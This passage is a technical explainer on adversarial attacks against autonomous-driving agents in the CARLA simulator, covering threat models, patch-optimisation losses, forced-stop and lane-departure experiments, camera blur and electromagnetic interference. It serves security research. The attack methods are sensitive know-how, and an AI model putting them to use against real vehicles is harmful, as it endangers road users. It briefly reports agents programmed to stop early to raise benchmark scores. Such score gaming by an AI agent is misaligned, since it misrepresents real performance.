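# Threat models for attacking autonomous vehicles through their sensors: forced stops, lane departures and attacker access

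## What a driving agent is and what a threat model for it must state

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey without a person working the controls. It relies on cameras, radar, LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses) and a satellite-positioning receiver. Anyone who can change what reaches these sensors may be able to change how the vehicle moves without touching it or breaking into its computers. Security researchers have tried this with printed patterns, false satellite signals, laser light and ordinary objects by the roadside.

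Forced stops and lane departures recur in that work. In a forced stop, an attacker makes the vehicle brake or stay still when conditions on the real road don't warrant it. In a lane departure, an attacker makes the vehicle cross the boundary of the lane it should be in. How much we can learn about risk from a demonstration of either depends on its threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows about the target and can change. It also depends on whether the researchers measured the vehicle's movement or only the output of one piece of software inside it.

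### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

These attacks target a driving agent, the whole system that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. It includes learned models, controllers and hand-written rules. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the code of nine open-source agents from a public competition and drew a common structure from them. The parts of that structure are easiest to see by following a single camera frame through it.

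The frame is a grid of colour values that arrives with other readings. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) groups everything that arrives at time t into one bundle, x_t, which holds images from several cameras, LiDAR and radar returns, satellite position, speed, and acceleration and rotation from an inertial unit. The agent is a function A that turns this bundle into three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake: y_t = A(x_t). In the paper's simulator runs, the agent repeated this step twenty times a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 70 centimetres between frames. All nine agents in the inventory by Wong and colleagues use camera images, seven also use GPS target points that mark out the route, and three use LiDAR. Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate of position or surroundings.

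A learned model, normally a neural network, processes the frame next. In three of the nine agents, the model outputs control commands directly. In five, it outputs waypoints, a short list of future positions for the car, and one agent, TCP, uses both. Waypoints encode speed as well as direction. Points that stretch far ahead of the car in a straight line mean "straight on, fast", while points bunched around the car mean "stop".

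A list of positions cannot turn a steering wheel, so these agents pass the waypoints to a PID controller, a standard piece of control engineering much older than neural networks. It compares a desired value (say, the direction of the waypoints) with the actual one (the direction in which the car is heading) and computes a correction from the gap between them, the error. The letters stand for three terms that the controller adds together:

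- The proportional term grows with the present error: the further off the car is, the harder the correction.
- The integral term adds up past error, so that a small offset that never goes away, from a sloping road for instance, eventually produces enough correction to remove it.
- The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. It eases the correction off as the car approaches the desired heading, which limits overshoot and weaving.

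Part of the sum depends on earlier moments, so the steering command at any instant is not simply the model's latest output.

Hand-written rules may then override the result. In NEAT and TCP, two of the nine agents, a rule compares the waypoints with the next GPS target point. If the waypoints point too far away from the target, the agent discards them and steers towards the target instead. The designers added such rules to catch ordinary model errors, not attacks, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused mistakes in undisturbed driving. The final commands go to the actuators that move the wheels and brakes. As the car moves, the next frame shows the road from a slightly different place.

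### Modular stacks, end-to-end agents and the person in the driver's seat

The older way to build a self-driving system is a modular stack. Separate teams build modules for perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), prediction (what others will do) and planning (what path to take), and each module passes a readable result to the next, such as a box around a pedestrian. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits this layout with making systems easier to debug and letting engineers replace one part at a time. The drawback is that the modules may not work well together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning, and that a planner may work from delayed or coarse summaries of what the sensors recorded.

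An end-to-end agent learns to turn sensor readings into driving output as one task, with driving as the training objective. Guan and colleagues stress that many current systems contain maps, object representations and safety filters, and they count a system as end-to-end if training couples those parts to the final driving behaviour. An agent can therefore be end-to-end even if a PID controller and a GPS rule follow its network.

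*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, reported that industry used modular designs and that end-to-end ones served only for demonstration. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a field that has since moved towards end-to-end systems and, more recently, towards generative ones that borrow from language and diffusion models. This change can make attacks harder to detect because, as Sahu and colleagues note, many detection methods inspect intermediate results such as bounding boxes, which an end-to-end agent may not provide.

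A threat model must also state whether a person in the target vehicle is watching the road. The engineering body SAE defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must monitor it constantly and be ready to take over. At Level 3 the driver may look away under set conditions but must respond when prompted. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited domain, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. An attack on a Level 2 car must cause harm before an attentive driver corrects the steering or presses the accelerator. In a driverless taxi, nobody is there to do either. Wong and colleagues assume driverless operation and conclude that their attacker need not disguise a printed pattern. That seems fair for the moment of the attack, but a conspicuous pattern may not stay up for long.

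### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), sorts attackers' goals into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Shen and colleagues class a forced stop as an integrity violation, even though it takes the car out of service, because the attacked component still delivers its output on time but the output is wrong. They call the resulting harm "mobility degradation" and list it alongside safety hazards and traffic-rule violations. A lane departure can be both a hazard and a violation.

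An attacker's goal also needs a measure. For a forced stop, it is how long the car stands still or how hard it brakes. For a lane departure, it is usually lateral deviation, the sideways distance in metres from the lane centre or the intended path. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so an attack that shifts it by 30 centimetres causes a deviation but not a lane departure. Some attackers, such as those in the study by Sahu and colleagues, have no specific outcome in mind and only want to disrupt normal driving.

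Shen and colleagues classify attacks by the capability they require, which may be altering the physical surroundings, acting on the sensor itself, or accessing the car's software. Sensor attacks include spoofing, which means sending false signals so that a sensor reports something that is not there. In their survey, 63.0% of attacks altered the surroundings, 27.8% acted on the sensor and 11.1% needed software access.

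A threat model must state what the attacker cannot do as well as what they can. In Wong and colleagues' model, the attacker can print a pattern and fix it to a road, sign or building that the car will pass, but cannot alter it afterwards or tamper with the GPS or LiDAR readings. In Sahu and colleagues' model, the attacker can disturb the camera images, continuously or at intervals, but does not interfere with any other sensor.

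### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Many of these attacks rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. In early work on image classifiers, the alterations were often too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a model give a wrong output when a camera captures it. The patch can be conspicuous, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

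The search for such a pattern is the training of a neural network turned around. In training, the images stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the errors are small. In the attack the weights stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the image. Wong and colleagues give a formula for this, which simplifies to:

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{x \in X} A\big(M(x+p)\big) + R(p)$$

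Here p is the pattern, X is a set of images of the scene, and x + p is one of those images with the pattern in it. M is the learned model, and M(x + p) is its output for the altered image. A is the attack loss (not the agent A of the earlier notation), a number that shrinks as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. For a forced stop, it shrinks as the waypoints move closer to the car. The sum runs over many images so that a single pattern works throughout the car's approach. R penalizes patterns that would not survive printing or would otherwise be impractical.

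M stands for the model, not the agent. The formula omits the PID controller and the GPS rules, which come after M.

### What the attacker knows

To solve the problem efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to reduce the loss. The levels of access differ mainly in how the attacker obtains the gradient.

An attacker with white-box access knows the internals and can compute the gradient exactly, but authors apply the term to different things. NIST uses it for full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, and defends studying such strong attackers as a worst-case test. Shen and colleagues use it for complete knowledge of the driving system, including the sensor parameters. The attacker in Wong and colleagues has the weights of the camera model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository, but no access to the controller,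 the rules or the other sensor inputs. This attacker has white-box access to the model but much weaker access to the agent, so the term is informative only when the component is named.

Grey-box access means that the attacker knows part of the target, such as its architecture or one shared module, but not all of it.

An attacker with black-box access does not know the target's internals but can still optimise a pattern in two ways. The first is to query the target, submitting inputs and using the outputs to estimate which changes help. NIST reports that recent methods for image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is feasible for someone with a copy of the software on a bench, but not for someone at the kerb waiting for a particular car. The second is transfer, in which the attacker prepares the pattern on a model they do have, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also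 works on the target. It sometimes does, apparently because models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. Sahu and colleagues forbid queries but allow surrogates, as well as crude disturbances such as blur, which need no gradient.

The border between grey-box and black-box attacks is not settled either. Shen and colleagues class some attackers who lack a model's weights but can read its confidence scores as grey-box, whereas NIST classes attacks based on such scores as black-box. Using their definitions, Shen and colleagues counted 66.7% of attacks as white-box, 24.1% as grey-box and 9.3% as black-box.

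### From a wrong output to a wrong movement

An attack succeeds at the component level if it changes the output of one model or module, and at the system level if it changes what the vehicle does. Component-level success does not guarantee system-level success. A detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter, or miss it for a few frames while the tracking module estimates its position from earlier ones. In the patch experiments by Wong and colleagues, some patterns shifted the model's intended direction, but the car stayed in its lane.

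Researchers have often left this step untested. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the works they surveyed included any system-level evaluation. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. They also ran attacks on stop-sign detection through a complete simulated system, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that the component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

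The kind of test also matters. In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded sensor readings to the agent and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but the agent's output doesn't change the recording, so a swerve in one frame has no effect on the next. Guan and colleagues warn that the error figures often fail to capture collisions, progress along the route or recovery from the agent's own mistakes. Planners given only the car's own position and speed, without camera images, have achieved error figures similar to those of far more elaborate systems.

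In a closed-loop test, as in real driving, the agent's actions change what it senses next. This can help or hinder an attack. A small steering error may put the car at an angle that was rare in its model's training data, which makes the next output worse; Sahu and colleagues describe errors that cascade in this way. The car may also drive past the attacker's pattern and recover. A closed-loop test requires a real vehicle or a simulator. Running the complete agent on a recording is not enough, because the agent's actions cannot change the recorded input.

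### CARLA and its Leaderboard

Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders towns, traffic and weather and supplies an agent with sensor readings. Its developers also run the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which agents drive set routes through realistic traffic situations. The Leaderboard specifies which sensors an agent may use and how it sends commands to the car, so researchers can test the same attack on several agents without building a vehicle for each.

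CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines three quantities for each route. Route completion is the percentage of the route distance that the agent covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1.0, and every infraction multiplies it by a coefficient below one. The driving score is route completion times infraction penalty, with a maximum of 100. An agent that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian (coefficient 0.5) and runs one red light (0.7) has a penalty of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and a driving score of 100 × 0.35 = 35.

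A forced stop lowers the score mainly through route completion, because the Leaderboard ends a route once an agent has taken no action for 180 simulated seconds. The score is a less clear measure of lane departures. Distance driven off the road does not count towards route completion, but the route ends only if the car strays more than 30 metres from it, so a short excursion that hits nothing may barely lower the score. Sahu and colleagues therefore also report the distance from the lane centre.

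Because the penalty multiplied with each infraction, an agent could score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. An agent that runs a red light in every fifth of its route and commits no other infraction scores 60 × 0.7³, or 20.6, if it stops at 60% of the distance, and 100 × 0.7⁵, or 16.8, if it drives to the end. Some competitors programmed their agents to end the run early for this reason. An attacker who forced such an agent to stop at the 60% mark would have raised its driving score, which is a good reason to report route completion separately.

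Version 2.0 kept the multiplication, but CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* added penalties for driving too slowly and for exceeding a scenario's time limit. CARLA changed the formula in version 2.1, in March 2025, citing early stopping as the reason. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each infraction adds its coefficient to a sum, and the penalty is 1 divided by (1 + that sum). More serious infractions therefore now have higher coefficients instead of lower ones.

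| Infraction | Multiplier in 1.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The agent with one pedestrian collision and one red light now scores 100 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.4), about 41.7 instead of 35, for the same driving. The agent that keeps running red lights gets 27.3 if it stops at 60% of the route and 33.3 if it finishes, so stopping early no longer raises its score. CARLA advises against comparing scores from 2.1 with those from 2.0. Wong and colleagues ran their attacks under Leaderboard 1.0, as did Sahu and colleagues, whose reported driving scores follow the older rule, which multiplies penalties.

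## Printed patches that stop or steer agents in the CARLA simulator

Wong and colleagues tried to cause both forced stops and lane departures in the same driving agents, using the same kind of patch and the same access. The stopping patches worked on all three agents. The steering patches changed the models' predicted path, but the cars kept to their lanes until the researchers switched off part of the agents' code. This difference needs explaining, because other groups had earlier pushed simulated cars out of their lanes with means as simple as black paint.

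### Painted lines and a video billboard

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted plain black lines on the road in an early version of CARLA. Their main target was a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. It took in the camera image, the speed and a command such as "turn right", and output steering, acceleration and braking directly.

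They ran the simulator with one arrangement of lines, scored how far the steering departed from that of an undisturbed run, and used a search procedure called Bayesian optimisation to pick the next arrangement from the scores so far. This method doesn't use the network's gradient, so it needs only black-box access, but it takes many queries. Each scenario took 1,000 runs of 20 to 40 seconds, or roughly six to eleven hours of simulator time.

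Right turns were the easiest to disrupt. Over 600 runs guided by the search, the car entered the opposing lane every time on the right turn, 99.8% of the time on the left turn and 77.3% of the time on a straight road. It also hit something in 95.2% of the right-turn runs. The search concentrates on arrangements that already work, so these figures overstate the chance that any one painted line would cause a crash.

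When Boloor and colleagues used the sum of the steering angles as the score, the share of straight-road runs that ended in the wrong lane fell from 77.3% to 1%. The car had veered off and then steered back, and the two movements cancelled out in the sum. It could steer back because its training had included cars displaced at random from their proper position.

They also tried to make the car take a different turn at a junction without committing any infraction, which was much harder. The highest success rate was 25.9%, for making cars go straight when they should have turned right. No pattern made a car turn left when it should have gone straight.

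In *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022) assumed a better-equipped attacker, with a roadside billboard that plays video and tracks the approaching car with a camera. The picture changes with the car's position, so the attacker can keep correcting the car's path as it drives past. In CARLA, the car followed a trajectory the attacker chose. In describing an earlier version, NYU Tandon, the team's engineering school, mentions unintended lane changes and cars leaving the road. *PCLA* (2025), a paper on a framework for testing CARLA agents, cites a study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues in which a printed roadside patch altered a car's trajectory.

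Wong and colleagues point out that Boloor's and Patel's groups both attacked a model written for CARLA 0.8. The network that Boloor's group attacked sent its steering output straight to the car. Later agents pass the network's output through a controller and often hand-written rules, so the older experiments could not show whether deceiving the network is enough to change how such a car drives.

### The attacker in the 2025 study

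The attacker has white-box access to the camera model but no access to the controller, the rules or the other sensor inputs. The patch may be conspicuous, but it cannot change once in place, unlike the billboard of Patel and colleagues.

Besides the weights, preparing the patch required camera images and records of the car's state, which Wong and colleagues collected by driving the target agent itself through the chosen place several times in the simulator. They then used the position and optical properties of the agent's cameras to work out how the patch would look in each image. An attacker without the car would need recordings from a similar vehicle and a good estimate of where the cameras sit. An attacker could plausibly get these for a common model of car, but they are a further kind of access, and errors in the estimate would presumably weaken the patch.

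### Three agents and two places

The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, all drive by camera without LiDAR, but they produce their commands differently.

TCP, from Wu, Yan and colleagues' *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2022), has a single forward camera and two branches. One branch predicts four waypoints, the other predicts driving commands, and TCP blends the results. NEAT, from Chitta, Prakash and Geiger's *NEAT* (2021), has three cameras that together cover the half-circle in front of the car. It predicts waypoints and also labels the scene as if from above, marking roads, obstacles and traffic lights. Rails, from Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl's *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021), chooses among 28 actions at each step instead of using waypoints: nine steering positions combined with three throttle levels, plus one action for braking.

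Wong and colleagues ran all the tests in Town 2, an urban map in CARLA. They marked every straight, bend and junction on the map, then chose one straight road and one right-hand bend as test sites. Without a patch, all three agents drove through both sites without an infraction. The researchers used the code and weights that the agents' developers had submitted to the Leaderboard and inserted the patches into the simulated scene, so all the components that process the network's output were in place during the attacks.

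### The stopping loss

For a model that outputs driving commands, the stopping loss is 1 − b, where b is the braking output, from 0 for none to 1 for full braking. For a model that outputs waypoints, it is the sum of their squared distances from the car:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(x_i^2 + y_i^2\right)$$

The car is at (0, 0), with y pointing forwards and x to the side. If the model predicts four waypoints straight ahead, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, their squared distances add up to a loss of 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. If a patch shrinks all four distances tenfold, the loss becomes 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.3, a hundredth of what it was. Squaring gives the far waypoints the most weight. The one at 4 metres contributes more than half of the 30, so the optimisation affects the far end of the planned path most strongly.

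Shrinking the gaps between waypoints makes the car brake because TCP's controller derives the desired speed from those gaps. The waypoints are half a second apart in time, so a gap of 1 metre means 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h, and a gap of 10 centimetres means 0.2 metres per second. *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* (2024) lists a "brake speed" of 0.4 among the controller's settings. If this is a threshold in metres per second, as it appears to be, a 10-centimetre gap puts the desired speed below it and the car brakes.

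A car at normal town speed is further from that threshold. At 29 km/h it covers about 4 metres in half a second, so the loss starts near 480 and has to fall to about 1.2 before the gaps correspond to a speed of 0.4 metres per second.

This loss does not depend on direction. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, point out that when all the waypoints collapse to one spot, the steering signal is undefined and the controller needs an extra rule to handle it. The undefined steering does not matter to an attacker who wants the car to stand still.

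### The steering loss

For a lane departure, the attacker has to hit a target, a particular direction at a particular speed. The loss adds up two squared errors:

$$A = \delta\,(v - v^*)^2 + \varepsilon\,(s - s^*)^2$$

Here v and s are the speed and steering that follow from the model's output, v\* and s\* are the values the attacker wants, and δ and ε set how much each error counts. The speed term is presumably there because a car that stops will not leave its lane.

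For waypoints, the speed term compares the length of the predicted path with a target. The steering term uses the angle between straight ahead and a line from the car to each waypoint, divided by 90 degrees. If left is negative, a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left is 5.7 degrees off centre, or −0.063 on this scale. For an attacker's target of −0.2, the squared error is about 0.019. The loss averages these errors over all the waypoints.

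The formula in the paper doesn't quite do this. As printed, it gives about 0.06 for a waypoint slightly to the left and 1.94 for one equally far to the right, so the value jumps when the waypoint is straight ahead, as it usually is on a straight road. The error is probably in the notation, not the code, because the patches did shift the models' predictions in the intended direction.

### All three agents stopped

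Wong and colleagues tested the stopping patches on the straight road. With TCP, they compared four conditions: no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch optimised without correction for the simulator's lighting and camera effects, and a patch optimised with that correction. Only the corrected patch stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same result. The noise control rules out the simplest explanation, that TCP brakes for any strange rectangle on the road.

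Corrected patches also stopped NEAT and Rails. In all three cases the car failed to complete its route, so these are system-level successes.

The evidence is weaker for NEAT and Rails because the study reports results for the noise and uncorrected patches only for TCP. This matters for NEAT, which often gets stuck even without an attack and so might also stop for a random pattern. In the May 2022 Leaderboard results that Wu and colleagues reproduce, NEAT got stuck 5.2 times per kilometre, compared with 0.56 times for TCP and 0.47 for Rails. However, NEAT did drive this particular road cleanly without a patch.

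The agents' designs suggest why they are easy to stop. The GPS-based rules in NEAT and TCP correct the steering direction, so they would not cancel an unwarranted stop. When TCP's Leaderboard version combines its two branches, it also takes the stronger of the two braking values, but on a straight road it averages the steering. A patch that makes either branch brake hard therefore stops the car, while one that changes the steering of only one branch has half the effect. Taking the stronger braking value is still a sensible precaution against ordinary errors, such as one branch missing a pedestrian.

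The other two agents, NEAT and Rails, have their own weaknesses. NEAT's model sends its controller a red-light signal along with the waypoints, so a false red light would be a second way to halt the car. Rails chooses among 28 actions, and an attack only has to make it choose a particular one. When Rails brakes, it does not steer or accelerate.

Jaeger and colleagues describe a tendency of waypoint models that may also help an attacker. Their model learned to copy a driver program that used only four target speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h. The model also produced all the speeds in between, because it averaged over possible futures when it was uncertain. For instance, it slowed down for a green light because the light might turn red. The study used a different agent, TransFuser, but if NEAT and TCP behave in the same way, an image can slow the car just by making the model less certain.

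It is less clear how far the result carries over to a real printed patch, because of how the simulation handled lighting. Simulated daylight in CARLA bleached the patches, so the colours the camera recorded no longer matched those the optimisation had produced. Wong and colleagues considered modelling this effect but eventually switched off the lighting for the patch, which then showed its colours at full strength regardless of the sun, like a glowing panel. Without this correction, TCP drove past the patch without stopping. Wong and colleagues did vary brightness, contrast and saturation slightly during optimisation to make the pattern more tolerant, but an attacker who puts a printed patch outdoors cannot control the sunlight.

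The patches were also large. The paper gives 4 m² for the stopping patch and 6 m² for each of the two patches in a steering attack. It uses the same notation for pixel sizes, so it may well mean squares 4 and 6 metres on a side, which would make a single steering patch wider than an ordinary lane.

### The aim angle changed but the car's path did not

The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and, on the right-hand bend, to make it accelerate straight ahead and miss the turn. Wong and colleagues tested the patches on the TCP and NEAT agents, and at first every patch failed.

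To find out why, they compared the aim angle, which is the direction the controller takes from the model's waypoints, with the steering command that reached the car in each frame. The attack had succeeded at the component level but failed at the system level. On the straight road, the patches swung TCP's aim angle to the left, but no left-steering command followed. On the bend, they weakened the right turn in the aim angle for about 30 frames (1.5 seconds at 20 frames a second), but the car still steered round the bend.

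The researchers then bypassed the model and set the aim angle to a constant left turn. Neither car left its lane, because the GPS-based rules replaced that direction with their own. This is stronger evidence than the failure of the patches, since it shows that even a patch with complete control over the predicted direction would have failed at these places.

With TCP's rules disabled, the same patches pushed the car out of its lane, so the rules had been preventing the departure. The result does not count as an attack under the threat model, because the attacker cannot edit the agent's code. On the bend, the patch also weakened the right turn in NEAT's aim angle, but even with the rules disabled, the car steered right and stayed on course.

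| Test | TCP | NEAT | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping patch | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Steering patch, complete agent | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | No test reported |
| Aim angle set by hand, complete agent | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | No test reported |
| Steering patch, GPS rules disabled | Left lane | Stayed in lane | No test reported |
| Aim angle set by hand, GPS rules disabled | Left lane | Left lane | No test reported |

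The empty column for Rails is unfortunate, because a steering patch against it would have been the natural way to test whether the rules explain the difference between the older results and the new ones. Wong and colleagues list Rails as an agent that takes no GPS target points and outputs commands directly, so it would lack the protection that saved TCP. Of the three agents, it is also the most like the network that Boloor and colleagues steered off the road with painted lines.

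### Why NEAT kept its lane without the rules

Wong and colleagues think NEAT's PID controller is the likely reason. Because the controller also responds to past errors, it can reduce the effect of a disturbance that lasts only a second or so.

Two facts suggest this is not the whole explanation. When the researchers set NEAT's aim angle by hand with the rules off, the command passed through the controller and the car left its lane. Wu and colleagues also state that TCP uses the same PID settings as NEAT, but TCP's controller did not stop the patch from working.

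A weak patch would explain the result at least as well. The patch made NEAT's model predict a gentler right turn, whereas the hand-set angle was a constant left turn. The two inputs differed in size, direction and duration, so the comparison can't show whether the controller or the patch made the difference. A useful test would feed the controller an angle of the size and duration that the patch produced, then increase it until the car leaves its lane.

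NEAT's model might also be harder to deceive because Chitta and colleagues feed it the position of the next GPS target for every waypoint it computes. Disabling the rule afterwards therefore does not remove the GPS information.

Jaeger and colleagues found that target points have a strong effect. They trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with commands strayed from its route 0.86 times per kilometre, while the version with target points never did. When they forced cars out of their lanes, models with target points predicted a path back towards the nearest target point. But TCP's model also receives target points and the patch still worked on it, so they cannot be the full explanation either.

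In the May 2022 results, NEAT left the road 2.7 times per kilometre with no attacker present, compared with 0.02 times for TCP, so these findings do not make NEAT the safer car.

### How much protection the GPS rules give

Wong and colleagues analyzed the routes in all the Leaderboard's driving scenarios and calculated that TCP's GPS-based rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2. They did not place patches at all those locations. Attacks may also fail in the remaining locations, because a patch would still have to change the model's output by enough, and for long enough, to affect how the controller steers the car.

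The protection depends on unusually accurate target points, which come from a map and lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. A car on a real street would need a map and a position estimate accurate to well under a lane's width to get the same benefit, and an attacker who could falsify the position might be able to use the rule to attack the car.

Target points can also cause the error that the rule prevents. Jaeger and colleagues show TCP and TransFuser at bends where the next target point lay some distance beyond the turn. The models' waypoints tilted straight towards it, and the cars cut into the opposing lane even though no attacker was involved.

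An attacker who knew the rules could plan around them, and Wong and colleagues propose that future threat models include knowledge of an agent's code and configuration. The attacker in their study has only the weights, so the failed steering attacks at two places don't show that the agents would withstand someone who had read their source code, which is public for all three.

### Newer agents

The three agents date from 2021 and 2022, and none uses LiDAR. Agents that combine cameras with LiDAR could be more or less vulnerable to the patches. Sahu and colleagues tested two such agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, against other kinds of camera interference.

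Some later designs would also need a different loss. TransFuser++, which Jaeger and colleagues built after their analysis, outputs a path with points at fixed distances and chooses a target speed separately. Shrinking its path would not make the controller slow down, so a stopping attack would have to target the speed output. That output could be an easy target because it is a weighted average over a few possible speeds, including zero, but that would need testing. *PCLA* describes software that runs several driving agents in the latest version of CARLA, which should make such a test easier than it was for Wong and colleagues, who worked with version 0.9.10.

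## Camera interference by an attacker who knows nothing about the agent

Wong and colleagues used each camera model's weights and recordings from the agent's own cameras to prepare patches meant to cause a particular movement. Sahu and colleagues tested an attacker who has neither the weights nor the recordings and cannot query the agent. This attacker degrades the camera images without aiming for a particular movement.

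Blurring every camera frame made both of the study's agents leave their lanes and drive into obstacles, even though their LiDAR kept working normally. Most of the other results are harder to interpret because each seems to come from a single run on a single route.

### Blur, coloured strips and ghost objects

The blur imitates an attack with sound. Some cameras have an image stabiliser, which senses shaking and compensates for it. Sound can make its motion sensors register shaking that isn't there, and the stabiliser then blurs the picture by compensating for it. Sahu and colleagues simulated this by blurring the camera images directly, but do not say how strongly.

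According to *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), a study of attacks on object tracking, stabilisers typically cannot shift the picture by more than 1% to 3% of its width, which limits the blur a real attack can cause. A vibrating stabiliser also spends most of the exposure near the two ends of its swing, so edges appear double, unlike in an out-of-focus photograph. Without knowing the strength and shape of the simulated blur, we can't tell whether a loudspeaker could produce it.

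The second disturbance is electromagnetic. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, explain that a camera sends its picture row by row, and that a nearby transmitter can make some rows go missing. The software that rebuilds the picture then gets the colours wrong, which leaves coloured strips across the image. Liao and colleagues imitate the strips by swapping values between colour channels, and define three severity levels: 1 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 20 strips. Sahu and colleagues adopted this method.

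The simulated interference has a better physical basis than the blur. Liao and colleagues compared simulated images with 300 images from an earlier experiment that used real interference. A range of object detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on both sets, with no statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the two sets are equivalent, and the comparison tested object detectors rather than driving agents. Still, Sahu and colleagues offer no such comparison for the blur.

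The third disturbance adds ghost objects, which a detector reports although nobody looking at the picture would see them. The method comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Steal Now and Attack Later*. It pastes pieces of objects from public datasets into the image and then weakens them until no colour value differs from the original by more than a fixed bound, ε:

$$\max_i \left|x_i^{\text{adv}} - x_i\right| \le \varepsilon$$

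Here x is the original image, x^adv is the altered one, and i runs over all the colour values. Sahu and colleagues used bounds of 4 and 8. If these refer to the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value changes by more than about 3% of the scale.

Chen and colleagues instead wanted to flood a detector with false objects so that it would take longer to process each image. That delay could not appear in the driving tests, because Sahu and colleagues ran CARLA in a mode where the simulator waits for the agent's response before advancing. Chen and colleagues also let their attacker check candidate images against the target. Sahu and colleagues forbid this, so their attacker has to rely on a surrogate, which they do not name.

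The three disturbances require very different access. An attacker can use sound and radio signals from outside the car, but must get near the cameras. To add ghost objects, the attacker must alter the digital image between the camera and the agent, which in practice means breaking into the car's software or wiring. Such an attacker may know nothing about the driving model, but has already got past a great deal of security.

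### The attack interval and the test route

Sahu and colleagues also varied how often the attacker interferes, using attack intervals of 1, 4 and 11. An interval of d means that the attacker disturbs every dth frame. At 20 frames a second, these intervals correspond to 20, 5 and just under 2 disturbed frames a second. Disturbing single frames is easy in software. Sound or radio interference would have to start and stop within about a twentieth of a second, so the longer intervals are probably less realistic for these kinds of attack.

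The first of the two agents, Transfuser (*TransFuser*, 2022), merges camera and LiDAR data in one network and predicts four waypoints. The second, Interfuser (Shao, Wang and colleagues, *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, 2022), predicts ten waypoints and also a map of surrounding objects and the state of any traffic light ahead. A "safety controller" uses this extra information to limit the car's speed.

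The test route, one of 36 in the Longest6 benchmark, runs for 1,130 metres through dense traffic in CARLA's Town 1. For each agent, Sahu and colleagues report one result without interference and 18 with it, covering different disturbances, strengths and intervals. The table shows some of these results. In all the disturbed runs it includes, the attacker interfered with every frame.

| Agent and interference | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Mean lateral deviation |
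|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, none | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.23 m |
| Transfuser, blur | 0.13 | 64.8% | 11 | 3 | 1.47 m |
| Transfuser, medium electromagnetic | 69.9 | 69.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 m |
| Transfuser, strong electromagnetic | 0.26 | 0.26% | 0 | 0 | 1.04 m |
| Interfuser, none | 74.2 | 74.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.14 m |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.47 | 9.2% | 2 | 1 | 5.13 m |
| Interfuser, ghost objects (ε = 4) | 70.0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.11 m |

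### Blur in every frame

Under continuous blur, Transfuser drove about 730 metres, hit something eleven times and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Sahu and colleagues do not list what it hit, but the penalty coefficients of Leaderboard 1.0 give it away. A driving score of 0.1263 for 64.83% of the route implies a penalty of about 0.00195. With eleven collisions and three red lights, that figure works out only if five of the collisions were with vehicles (0.6 each) and six with fixed objects (0.65 each):

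$$0.6^5 \times 0.65^6 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.968 \approx 0.00195$$

The factor 0.7³ stands for the red lights, and 0.968 for the 3.2% of its driving that took place outside its lane.

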